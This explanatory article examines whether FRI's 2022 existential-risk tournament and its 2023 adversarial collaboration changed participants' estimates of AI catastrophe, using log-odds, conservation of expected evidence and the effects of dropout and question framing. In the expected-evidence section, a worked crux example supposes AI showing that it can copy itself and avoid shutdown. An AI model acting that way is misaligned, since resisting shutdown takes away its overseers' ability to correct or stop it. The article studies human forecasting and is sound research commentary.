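# Did structured crux exercises change anyone's beliefs about AI risk?

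## What the exercises are and how a change of belief is measured

Crux exercises on AI risk are organised attempts to find out why people disagree about the dangers of artificial intelligence and what would change their minds. Since 2022, forecasters, AI researchers and lay audiences have taken part in several kinds, from a four-month tournament to debates that last an evening. In some, participants state their belief as a number at the start and again at the end, which makes it possible to test whether argument changes anyone's beliefs on the subject.

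The dispute is about how likely AI is, this century, to kill most or all people or permanently ruin civilisation. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, records both cases from 22 people who argued over the question for eight weeks in 2023. The worried participants pointed to fast progress, to the unsolved problem of giving a very capable system goals that humans can live with (the alignment problem), and to the incentives that make developers careless. The doubters replied that many separate things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing every human is hard, and that the case rests on theory with little observation behind it. At the start, the typical worried participant put the probability at 25% and the typical doubter put it at 0.10%.

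A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to an AI-caused catastrophe by a stated date. Exercises define catastrophe differently, and the definition affects the estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about *existential catastrophe* by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. When they asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the doubters' median answer was 1%, roughly ten times their figure for existential catastrophe.

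### Cruxes, and the exercises that look for them

A crux is a claim or future event that would change a person's view of the main question if they learned the truth about it. Suppose a man wants to buy a second-hand car and his partner doesn't. He will drop the idea if a mechanic finds that the frame has rusted through, and she will agree to buy if the frame is sound. The state of the frame is a crux for both of them. They may also disagree about the colour, but it is not a crux if settling it would bring them no nearer to a decision.

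People who talk about AI risk sometimes use "crux" for anything that would drastically change their minds, however improbable. Rosenberg and colleagues call such things "red flags" and keep "crux" for questions that matter in expectation, where the size of a change in belief is weighted by its probability. For a couple considering a year-old car, finding rust would be decisive, but neither expects any, so an inspection is hardly worth paying for. The value of information (VOI) scores how much a person expects an answer to change their own belief, and the value of discrimination (VOD) scores how much the answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people's beliefs.

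The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) produced two of the fullest numerical records. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in tournaments on short-range questions, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other relevant fields. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and, according to FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, persuasive arguments.

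The 2023 follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents restate each other's views and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. FRI recruited eleven "skeptics", mostly superforecasters with low estimates of AI existential risk, and eleven "concerned" participants with high estimates. The label "skeptic" is a little unfair, since several of them called a 1% risk alarming.

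Other exercises have left thinner numerical records, or none.

| Kind of exercise | Who takes part | What they do | Beliefs recorded before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | Superforecasters and domain experts | Forecast, exchange written arguments, revise | Yes for long-run risks; too patchily for short-run questions |
| Adversarial collaboration | Two groups with opposed estimates | Restate each other's case, look for cruxes, forecast again | Yes |
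| Conditional forecasts | Forecasters, often the same people | Give a risk estimate on the supposition that a named event happens | No; participants predict their own updates |
| Researcher dialogue, including double crux | Usually two people who work on AI | Look for claims on which their positions depend; in double crux, for one claim that both share | Seldom as probabilities |
| Argument map | The map's authors and its readers | Break the case for catastrophe into linked claims, sometimes with a probability on each | Seldom twice from the same person |
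| Public debate or talk | A live audience | Listen, and answer a survey at each end | Often |

Measuring a change of belief requires the same person to answer the same question twice, and such paired answers are hard to get. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses answers from the 89 people whose responses to two identical surveys the researchers could match. In the XPT, too few participants gave both an early and a late answer to the 45 shorter-run questions. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, admits in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that they therefore couldn't measure convergence on those questions, and calls this a flaw of the project.

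### The choice of scale

An update is a change in a person's stated probability between two elicitations (occasions when someone asks for that probability). Convergence means that the gap between two people's or groups' probabilities narrows, and polarization means that it widens. Whether a gap has narrowed or widened can depend on the scale used to measure it, as the 2023 medians show.

| | Start | End | Change |
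|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.02 points |
| Concerned median | 25% | 20% | −5 points |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | closed by about 20% |
| Skeptics' median in log-odds | −6.91 | −6.72 | +0.18 |
| Concerned median in log-odds | −1.10 | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | closed by about 8% |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1−p), so a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3 and 0.10% is odds of 1 to 999. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, smaller probabilities have negative log-odds, and doubling the odds always adds 0.69 to the log-odds.

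Log-odds are useful here because of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. A discovery that is twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't therefore doubles the odds that each person gives to catastrophe. The skeptic goes from 0.10% to about 0.20%, and the concerned participant goes from 25% to 40%. The skeptic can look stubborn for moving a tenth of a percentage point while the other moved fifteen points. But both reacted to the evidence in the same way, and their log-odds rose by the same amount.

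The scale also changes how much each group seems to have moved. The concerned group accounted for nearly all of the five percentage points by which the 2023 gap narrowed, but in log-odds the skeptics accounted for nearly two-fifths of the narrowing. The change looks larger as a ratio of the two medians, which fell by a third, from 250 to 167.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic scale for their crux scores because many of their forecasters gave low probabilities, where they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Karger said in the interview with 80,000 Hours that the choice of scale depends on how the numbers will be used. In the XPT, the experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction was 3% and the superforecasters' was about 0.3%. A cost-benefit calculation multiplies each probability by the harm from extinction, so the ratio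 matters, and the experts' expected harm is ten times the superforecasters'. But for a government that wants to keep the risk of a lesser catastrophe below 5%, the absolute figures matter, because the experts' 12% is above that limit and the superforecasters' 2% is below it.

Log-odds, however, magnify differences among tiny probabilities, which few people can judge. By the end of the 2023 project, the skeptics' answers ran from 0.0001% to 2%, a spread of 9.9 in log-odds, nearly twice the distance between the two groups' medians. Log-odds are also undefined at a probability of zero. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of the 163 XPT forecasters who answered the question on AI extinction had put it at exactly 0. An analyst has to drop these forecasters, replace their zeros with a small number, or use medians, which a few zeros do not distort.

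The median of eleven people is the sixth answer in order of size, so one or two people can shift it while the others keep the same answer, or the others can change their answers without shifting it. In the 2023 skeptic group, the median rose slightly but the mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so by the mean the skeptics moved *away* from the concerned group. The concerned group's mean also fell, from 28.4% to 23.8%, and the gap between the means narrowed by about 16% in percentage points but only about 2% in log-odds. Rosenberg and colleagues' phrase "mild convergence" is a fair description of the medians but a weaker one of the means.

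### How far anyone should expect to move

Calling an update small raises a more basic difficulty. A coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability, cannot expect their forecast to rise or fall on average.

Rosenberg and colleagues have an example that shows why. Alice gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks it 35% likely that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will be 28%. If it doesn't, 15.7%. Weight the two by their chances: 0.35 × 28% is 9.8%, 0.65 × 15.7% is 10.2%, and the sum is 20%, where she began. This has to come out even, because the probability of catastrophe is just the probability of catastrophe with the demonstration plus the probability of catastrophe without it. In general,

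P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C),

where U is the catastrophe and C the crux. The right-hand side is the average of Alice's possible future estimates. The left-hand side is her estimate today. Her expected update is therefore zero, though each actual update may be large.

This rule is usually called conservation of expected evidence. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a forum post, describes how some people apply it to those whose belief in AI risk keeps rising. They complain that anyone who can see the trend should move to the end of it now. The complaint holds only if the person could have predicted the rise. Someone may think each year that their estimate is more likely to fall than rise, be surprised each year, and raise it every time without being incoherent. But the rule does catch real mistakes. One skeptic in the 2023 project guessed that they had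 a 50% chance of revising their estimate within seven years, almost certainly upwards. When they noticed what that implied, they immediately raised the estimate tenfold.

The same arithmetic limits the chance a person can give to a large update. Let p be the person's estimate today, and let q be the chance they give to its later reaching some higher level t. The estimate is at least t in those futures and at least zero in the rest, so its average over all futures is at least q × t. That average equals p, so q can be at most p/t.

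For a skeptic at 0.1%, the chance of reaching 1% is at most 0.1/1, or 10%, and it is that high only if the estimate drops to zero in the other 90% of cases. A skeptic who sees a 5% chance of reaching 1% must expect an average estimate of about 0.05% in the remaining cases. The limit applies to reaching 1% at any time, not just to being at 1% on a chosen date. If the skeptic records the estimate on the day it first reaches 1%, or in 2100 if it hasn't by then, the expected value of the recorded estimate is still 0.1%, so the chance of reaching 1% is still at most 10%.

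By the same reasoning, a concerned participant at 25% can coherently give up to about a 75% chance to ending at 0.1% or below, because the estimate could rise to certainty in the remaining quarter of cases. A skeptic at 0.1% can give at most a 0.4% chance to ending at 25%. Both can therefore be reasonable even if the concerned participant thinks their own conversion is much more likely than the skeptic thinks theirs is. The rule applies only to people's expectations about their own future estimates. A skeptic can still confidently expect concerned participants to lower theirs, because the skeptic thinks the alarming evidence will not arrive.

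The zero rule also determines how much a person's estimate should move in total. If the current estimate is p, the squares of all the changes from now until the answer is known must add up to p(1−p) on average. At 25% this is 0.1875, the same total as 1,875 separate changes of one percentage point. If those were spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, there would be about four in any two months, some up and some down, for a typical net movement of around two points. Another forum post summarizes this in its title, *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. The total depends only on the expected change being zero, so it doesn't require history to unfold like a random walk, which a commenter on that post doubted. The even spacing is an assumption, though, and a poor one for anybody who expects the decisive events within twenty years.

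By this rough yardstick, a five-point drop in two months is more than twice the change a coherent person at 25% would typically see. For a coherent skeptic at 0.1%, most of the movement still to come is in rare, large jumps, and for long stretches between them the estimate falls very slightly. A skeptic who finishes two months at 0.12% has behaved much as a coherent skeptic should. That result would look the same whether the skeptic was open or closed to persuasion, so it can show that the skeptics met nothing they found surprising, but not that nothing would surprise them.

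Calling a change small requires a comparison, because five points is small relative to a gap of 25 but large relative to how much a belief ordinarily drifts.

### Updates that have nothing to do with the exercise

Suppose the numbers do move. The exercise may have had nothing to do with it.

Outside news is the obvious alternative explanation for a change of belief. The 2023 project ran in April and May, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, when politicians and the press were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited that reaction as the reason, and they might have lowered them without taking part in the project.

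Dropout can make a group's estimates seem to converge even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose five people give estimates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 50%. If the person at 50% leaves, the median falls from 10% to 7.5%. Matching each person's first answer to their last, as the Harvard researchers did, removes this artefact, but it leaves only the people who stayed, who may be more persuadable or more committed than those who left. Dropout was a real concern in the XPT, where about half of the experts left, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

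Seeing other people's estimates may also lead participants to change their own. One skeptic doubled an estimate after seeing that most others were higher. That may be sound reasoning, since other careful people's opinions are evidence, or it may be discomfort at standing out. Rosenberg and colleagues call the first informational influence and the second normative influence. They think the first is more likely in their project, but leave separating the two to later work. An audience that fills in a form minutes after applauding a speaker has had little time to hear outside news, but it is more exposed to pressure to conform.

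Recruiting people for their extreme answers can also make beliefs appear to change. Some of those answers will be extreme by accident, and the people who gave them tend to give a milder one next time without any persuasion. The 2023 design partly avoids this problem because participants gave a new first estimate after recruitment. Two of the eleven skeptics, whom FRI had picked for XPT estimates under 1%, started the new project at 3% and 1.5%. Their XPT estimates may have been low by accident, but the question had also widened from extinction to extinction or permanent collapse, which could explain the increase.

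A control group would deal with most of this. The organisers would recruit twice as many people, randomly choose half to meet their opponents, and ask the other half only for estimates on the same two dates. If the average fell from 25% to 20% among those who met their opponents and from 25% to 21% among the rest, the news would account for four points of the drop and the exercise for one. The 2023 project had no control group. Its researchers instead asked participants for their reasons, which is much better than nothing, but people are not always right about why they changed their minds. Some of the eleven skeptics gave mundane reasons, such as a typing error or a closer reading of the definition.

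### Noise from the question itself

Before the XPT began, its planners worried about whether people could answer such questions. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) distinguished bias in risk estimates, a systematic tendency to be too high or too low, from noise, which is random variation between people or excessive swings over time. They proposed giving forecasters practice with probabilities below 1%, and warned that a tournament would not get usable data if its questions gave forecasters no reliable way to express fine distinctions among rare events.

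In the public survey that accompanied the XPT, answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. The researchers asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, as a percentage. The median answer was 5%, and for extinction caused by AI it was 2%. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample a list of ten reference events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

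The first pair of answers differs by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. Readers of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the forum post that introduced the XPT report, called this six orders of magnitude, which is correct after rounding (5.9 and 5.8). The public's median for AI extinction fell by 13.3 in log-odds. The gap between the skeptics and the concerned was 5.8 in log-odds, and eight weeks of discussion narrowed it by 0.47.

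It is less clear why this happened. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, and a list that includes lightning and presidents encourages very small answers. One commenter thought odds alone would have much the same effect, because people associate them mostly with lotteries, and percentages with elections. Another suspected the examples were responsible. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving one group rare events in percentages and another group common events in odds. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that the tournament's own participants were less susceptible, the experts because most already had settled views and the superforecasters because they are fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect even a thousand times smaller could still be much larger than the difference between a 3% estimate and a 0.3% one.

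A biased form distorts before-and-after comparisons less than it distorts the estimates themselves. If the form pushes everyone's first and last answers up alike, much of the error cancels in the subtraction, provided the organisers keep the wording fixed. The subtraction does not remove noise, though. In 2023 FRI asked the concerned group how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI first killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. Their median answer was 37% with about ten minutes to think and 17% with about an hour.

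The noise is worst among the very low estimates. Removing one zero from 0.0001% moves a skeptic's estimate by 2.3 in log-odds, five times as much as the gap between the two groups' medians narrowed. The skeptic who had noticed that it was incoherent to expect to revise upwards went on to change the number of zeros again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic."

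## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

The XPT was based on the optimistic assumption that experts and good forecasters would move toward agreement if they had to explain their reasoning to each other for four months. By the end of the tournament, the experts had halved their estimate of extinction risk from AI. The superforecasters also lowered theirs slightly, which moved them away from the experts' view.

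### The participants

The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Some of FRI's posts swap the two numbers, including the write-up of the AI results that FRI produced with Rose Hadshar. But the table in that write-up has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80 of them. According to FRI's full report, 32 of the experts worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate, and 15 studied long-run risks in general. "AI experts" below therefore means about thirty people.

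The organisers wrote to research groups and university departments, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and received more than 500 applications. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the result was a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and in which many members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

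Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't join the tournament because they thought the experts were just wrong. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. Both kinds of absence would make the two groups' views look closer than they are and would remove people who were probably hard to persuade.

About 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished the tournament. This is consistent with the dropout rates a commenter gave on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which were 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts.

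### Four stages, and what the money rewarded

In the first stage, each person forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate teams, mixing experts from all the fields, and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, they merged the teams, and the two groups argued with each other for the first time. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

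The tournament took place in writing on an online platform. Participants gave reasons for their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Participants had to answer the questions about existential risks and a random selection of the 45 shorter-run questions, so extinction caused by AI was one topic among many. On that topic, they mostly argued about how fast AI would progress, whether its goals would fit human values, and whether people would give it control of anything important. Hadshar's summary of the team discussions also includes more practical disputes. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them. Their opponents replied that an AI might only need to succeed once.

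For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, the organisers set money aside and promised bonuses under a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected payment for reporting what they really believe. A small bonus paid in 2100, 78 years later, would motivate nobody, so for the long-run questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants earn money by predicting what superforecasters and experts will say.

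There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring makes forecasts more accurate. Karger and his colleagues had earlier split 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and given them short-run questions. One group got no reward for accuracy, another was paid for being right, and the third was rewarded for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups did about equally well, and both beat the unrewarded group. Whether this carries over to questions about the end of the century is unknown.

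The XPT's headline numbers for AI risk are medians of participants' own long-run estimates, which were not rewarded. Participants could earn money for separately predicting other people's estimates. Hadshar's write-up calls the long-run forecasts "incentivized", but that term fits these predictions better than the headline medians.

The tournament also offered cash prizes for persuasion, which went to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. FRI accurately wrote in its announcement that few minds changed despite monetary incentives for persuading others. However, the prizes gave nobody a monetary incentive to be persuaded, so a superforecaster who read a good argument and went from 0.5% to 2% earned nothing for the change.

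### How far the AI estimates moved

The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the final medians for AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
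| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Karger also gave 80,000 Hours the median forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the first stage, when people had forecast in private. The log-odds and ratios here are calculated from his figures.

| AI extinction by 2100 | First stage | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts' median | 6% | 3% | −3 points; −0.72 in log-odds |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.5% | 0.38% | −0.12 points; −0.28 in log-odds |
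| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.62 | closed by about 52% |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.54 | 2.09 | closed by about 18% |
| Ratio of the medians | 12 | 7.9 | down by about a third |

Karger described the gap as about tenfold both before and after, and concluded that there wasn't much convergence. That slightly understates the change. The gap closed by 0.45 in log-odds, almost the same as in the 2023 collaboration (0.47), and the tournament's gap was less than half as wide at the start.

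Both groups lowered their forecasts, and the gap narrowed only because the experts lowered theirs more. If each group had persuaded the other, the superforecasters would have raised theirs. The superforecasters may have persuaded the experts, or something outside the tournament may have lowered everyone's forecasts. Karger mentions the news of the time, which may have reassured people that AI safety was getting more attention. Even if the news lowered both groups' log-odds by the same 0.28, the experts' fell by another 0.45, which needs a different explanation.

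The superforecasters may not have caused the drop in the experts' forecasts. Karger's figures come from the beginning and end of the tournament, and the experts spent the second stage talking only to other experts, many of whom worked on nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate. Their forecasts may have fallen before they met any superforecasters. Like the 2023 project, the XPT had no control group that could show what caused the change.

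By the rough yardstick in the previous section, a coherent person at 6% would typically move about one and a half points in four months if evidence arrived evenly until 2100. The experts' median moved twice that, from 6% to 3%. A group's median should usually move less than one person's estimate, because the members' individual changes partly cancel out. So the experts' drop was either a real change of view or a lot of noise in a small group. The superforecasters' slight decline is about what a coherent person at 0.5% would show in any four months without alarming news.

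The convergence may have been noise. Karger said it was statistically significant at the 5% level if the forecasts are treated as independent, but he told listeners not to put much weight on the result. The forecasts weren't independent, because teammates read the same arguments and saw each other's numbers. Also, only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question.

Dropout probably didn't halve the experts' median. Half of all the experts had left by the end, but the final figure covers 29 of the 32 AI experts, so it almost certainly includes the last forecasts of people who had left. Someone who quit after the first stage would then count with the same forecast at the start and the end, which hides updating. Karger worried about this too, but thought the people who left wouldn't have changed their minds much anyway.

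FRI's announcement says that few minds changed "even among the most active participants". The experts' median still halved, which is possible because a few people can shift a median. The lack of change among active participants is some evidence against the view that more effort would have brought agreement, but activity on the platform isn't the same as hours spent on AI.

The two groups' forecasts moved closer together on at least one shorter-run question, about the computing power used for AI in 2030. The experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters. After discussion, the experts lowered theirs and the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount.

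Surveys that participants filled in before and after the tournament give less direct evidence of a change. One question asked them to divide $50 billion among the risks, assuming nobody was yet spending anything on them. Both groups gave AI the largest share before the tournament. Afterwards the experts still did, but the superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Both groups favoured AI in both surveys when asked where to put an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers. The superforecasters' priorities therefore seem to have shifted slightly away from AI, in line with their probabilities, but they still wanted more work on it.

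### Whether AI was a special case

FRI's announcement says that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the two disagreements are almost the same size when measured as ratios.

| Extinction by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
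| Causes not due to humans, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.0043% | about 1 |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The experts in the AI and nuclear rows are specialists in those fields. The asteroid row is Karger's favourite because it counts against simple explanations of the disagreement in the other rows. If experts just gave higher numbers for every danger, or if the two groups used tiny probabilities differently, they should have disagreed about asteroids as well. Anyone can work out a rate of asteroid impacts from the record of past ones, but there is no record of extinctions caused by nuclear weapons or AI. The disagreement went well beyond AI, and people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons.

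The final gaps between the groups don't show who changed their forecasts, though. The two groups probably agreed about asteroids all along, for example. Karger reported some convergence on extinction from AI by 2050 and by 2100, and on extinction from any cause, but very little on some of the other long-run risks. The fall in the forecast for extinction from any cause may partly reflect the change in the AI forecasts, since both groups considered AI the largest single source of extinction risk. If AI was unusual, it was because the experts changed their forecasts about it at all.

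The organisers left questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the tournament because the funders worried that discussing deadly pathogens in detail might spread dangerous ideas. They asked these questions only once, in the survey afterwards, so there are no earlier answers to compare and we can't tell whether discussion would have changed them. In that survey, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction was 0.01% from engineered pathogens and 0.0018% from natural ones.

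### Had the participants met the arguments?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at about 33%, wasn't inclined to defer to the tournament. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he objects that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He thinks a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, is too little for even a smart person to understand the subject. He adds that some of the "AI experts" may have worked on robot arms.

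Alexander relies on the account of Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and he thought the organisers had asked people to persuade each other on too many questions. There were 59, and participants were asked to concentrate on at least 15 assigned ones and encouraged to look at more. He would rather have argued about a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who found it a big mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Pearl, a researcher on causal reasoning, and the mystery began to look solvable. But the person probably had other doubts of the same kind, which the two never got to discuss.

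The complaint about thinness is well founded. Karger's team found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried gave much the same forecasts on the shorter-run questions. Many of those 45 questions therefore took up time without addressing what people disagreed about. They also couldn't settle later who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Karger now thinks he should have asked fewer questions and given the debate more structure.

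Karger followed the discussions as they happened and found some superb, while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In some exchanges, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster would answer that this was one philosopher's opinion, and they would get no further. One participant recalled in the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the participant had forgotten the reasoning behind the forecast.

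Alexander's charge that people didn't know the arguments is harder to judge, though it fits the superforecasters better than the experts. FRI reports that the expert sample included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, and McCluskey, by his own account, dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. Yet it was the AI experts, who presumably knew the arguments best, whose estimates moved. The superforecasters had more to learn, and they ended slightly further from the experts' view than they began. They may never have taken the arguments in, as Alexander thinks, or they may have understood them and found them weak. Their estimates would look the same either way, and FRI built its 2023 collaboration partly to find out which explanation was right.

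Karger responds that any study can be criticized for not having participants spend longer. He also thinks the XPT engaged its experts more than earlier studies of these risks did. Both points are reasonable, but the engagement may still have been too limited to change anyone's mind.

McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would be this century. Relevant evidence comes from a survey after the tournament, in which respondents estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, would exist by 2070. With that assumption, the median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered and from 2% to 6% among the experts who answered. Astral Codex Ten reprints a passage that understates the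 superforecasters' increase by comparing the 1% with 0.38%, the median for all superforecasters rather than for those who answered.

Assuming that AGI arrives narrows the gap by only about a sixth in log-odds, and widens it in percentage points. The comparison is loose, because the follow-up question also counted extinctions not caused by AI. The assumption also covers only AGI's arrival, so people could still disagree about how much more powerful AI would become. Still, most of the disagreement seems to be about what happens once AGI exists.

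After reading the results, Alexander lowered his own estimate from 33% to between 20% and 25%. This was a fall of 0.4 to 0.7 in log-odds, a larger change than the superforecasters made in four months. He was somewhat inclined to defer to the unnamed experts' forecasts. He became much less inclined to do so after reading the doubters' arguments in McCluskey's account, and so lowered his estimate less than he otherwise would have.

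### The reviews and the journal version

The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes expert reviews of research, released *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* in July 2024 and *Evaluation 2* three days later. *Deep Analysis*, a comparison of the 2023 report with the later journal article, lists the main criticisms. Claude, an AI model, wrote it at the Unjournal's request and nobody has verified it, so it is a starting point for further checking and does not replace the reviews.

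According to this list, the reviewers thought the confidence intervals failed to capture the real uncertainty. They wanted formal statistical tests and some measure of how much the forecasts depended on one another. They also asked whether dropout had biased the results, and whether the organisers had anchored people by showing them "Prior Forecasts", estimates that others had already published.

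Dependence is the most serious of these for judging whether beliefs changed. Forecasts from thirty experts who argue in a few teams carry less information than forecasts from thirty who have never met, and the significance of the fall in the experts' forecasts depends on how much less. Anchoring could also matter, because if everyone began by looking at the same published numbers, their first private forecasts were closer together than they would otherwise have been, and discussion had a smaller gap to close.

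*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), repeats the conclusion that neither side "materially moved the other's views". This is plainly right for the superforecasters, but whether it holds for the experts depends on why their risk estimates fell, since halving an estimate is itself a material change. According to *Deep Analysis*, the statistics are much as before, with medians and the same kind of confidence intervals. The article discusses dropout less than the 2023 report did.

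The interpretation changed more. In 2023 the researchers called it puzzling that rational forecasters, with money on offer, failed to converge. The article suggests that this is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, when embarrassment over a wrong forecast was decades away.

The article also seems more critical of the design. *Deep Analysis* quotes a new passage that compares the XPT with the Delphi method, in which experts revise their forecasts over several rounds, usually without knowing who said what. XPT participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. The researchers concede that this may have been a mistake, because people find it easier to change their minds in private. It is unclear how much this mattered, since one participant remembered the team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

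A new finding from Karger and colleagues suggests that the experts' median could have fallen without anyone being persuaded by an argument. They report that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, so seeing the other forecasts gave them a reason to lower their own. The superforecasters had less to learn from the forecasts. In Hadshar's figures, they were better than the experts at predicting what superforecasters would say and about as good at predicting what experts would say, so they probably had a fair idea of the experts' higher numbers before seeing them.

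## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between AI skeptics and the AI-concerned

After the XPT, Scott Alexander and others suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for worrying about AI. Other readers suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them and had rarely argued with a thoughtful skeptic. Testing either suspicion required more conversation. In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22 people from the two camps and gave them eight weeks to understand each other. Most of the disagreement remained at the end, and two people account for the small changes in the two groups' medians.

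### Who took part

FRI drew its eleven skeptics from XPT participants who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. It chose people who the researchers or fellow participants thought had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

For the concerned group, the researchers wanted good communicators who would probably put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. They then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew about AI, including people from the research organisations Epoch and Rethink Priorities. Several of these recruits had strong public records in forecasting short-run questions.

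Three of the eleven concerned participants were less worried than FRI had expected, at 10%, 9% and 4%. The most worried skeptic started at 3%, so the closest members of the two groups barely disagreed, even though the group medians were far apart.

### Eight weeks of reading and argument

FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them for each hour up to ten. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most FRI would pay for, while the median concerned participant worked 31, not far above the minimum of 24.

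Some of that difference came from the programme itself. FRI asked the skeptics to read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and other material on AI risk recommended by the foundation's staff. Most skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government body. The concerned participants had no equivalent programme on the arguments for skepticism.

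The project was therefore a tougher test of Alexander's complaint than of the opposite complaint. If superforecasters gave low estimates because they hadn't heard the arguments, spending 80 hours with those arguments and the people who make them should have raised their estimates. It is still unclear whether similar time with skeptics and their arguments would lower an AI safety researcher's estimate.

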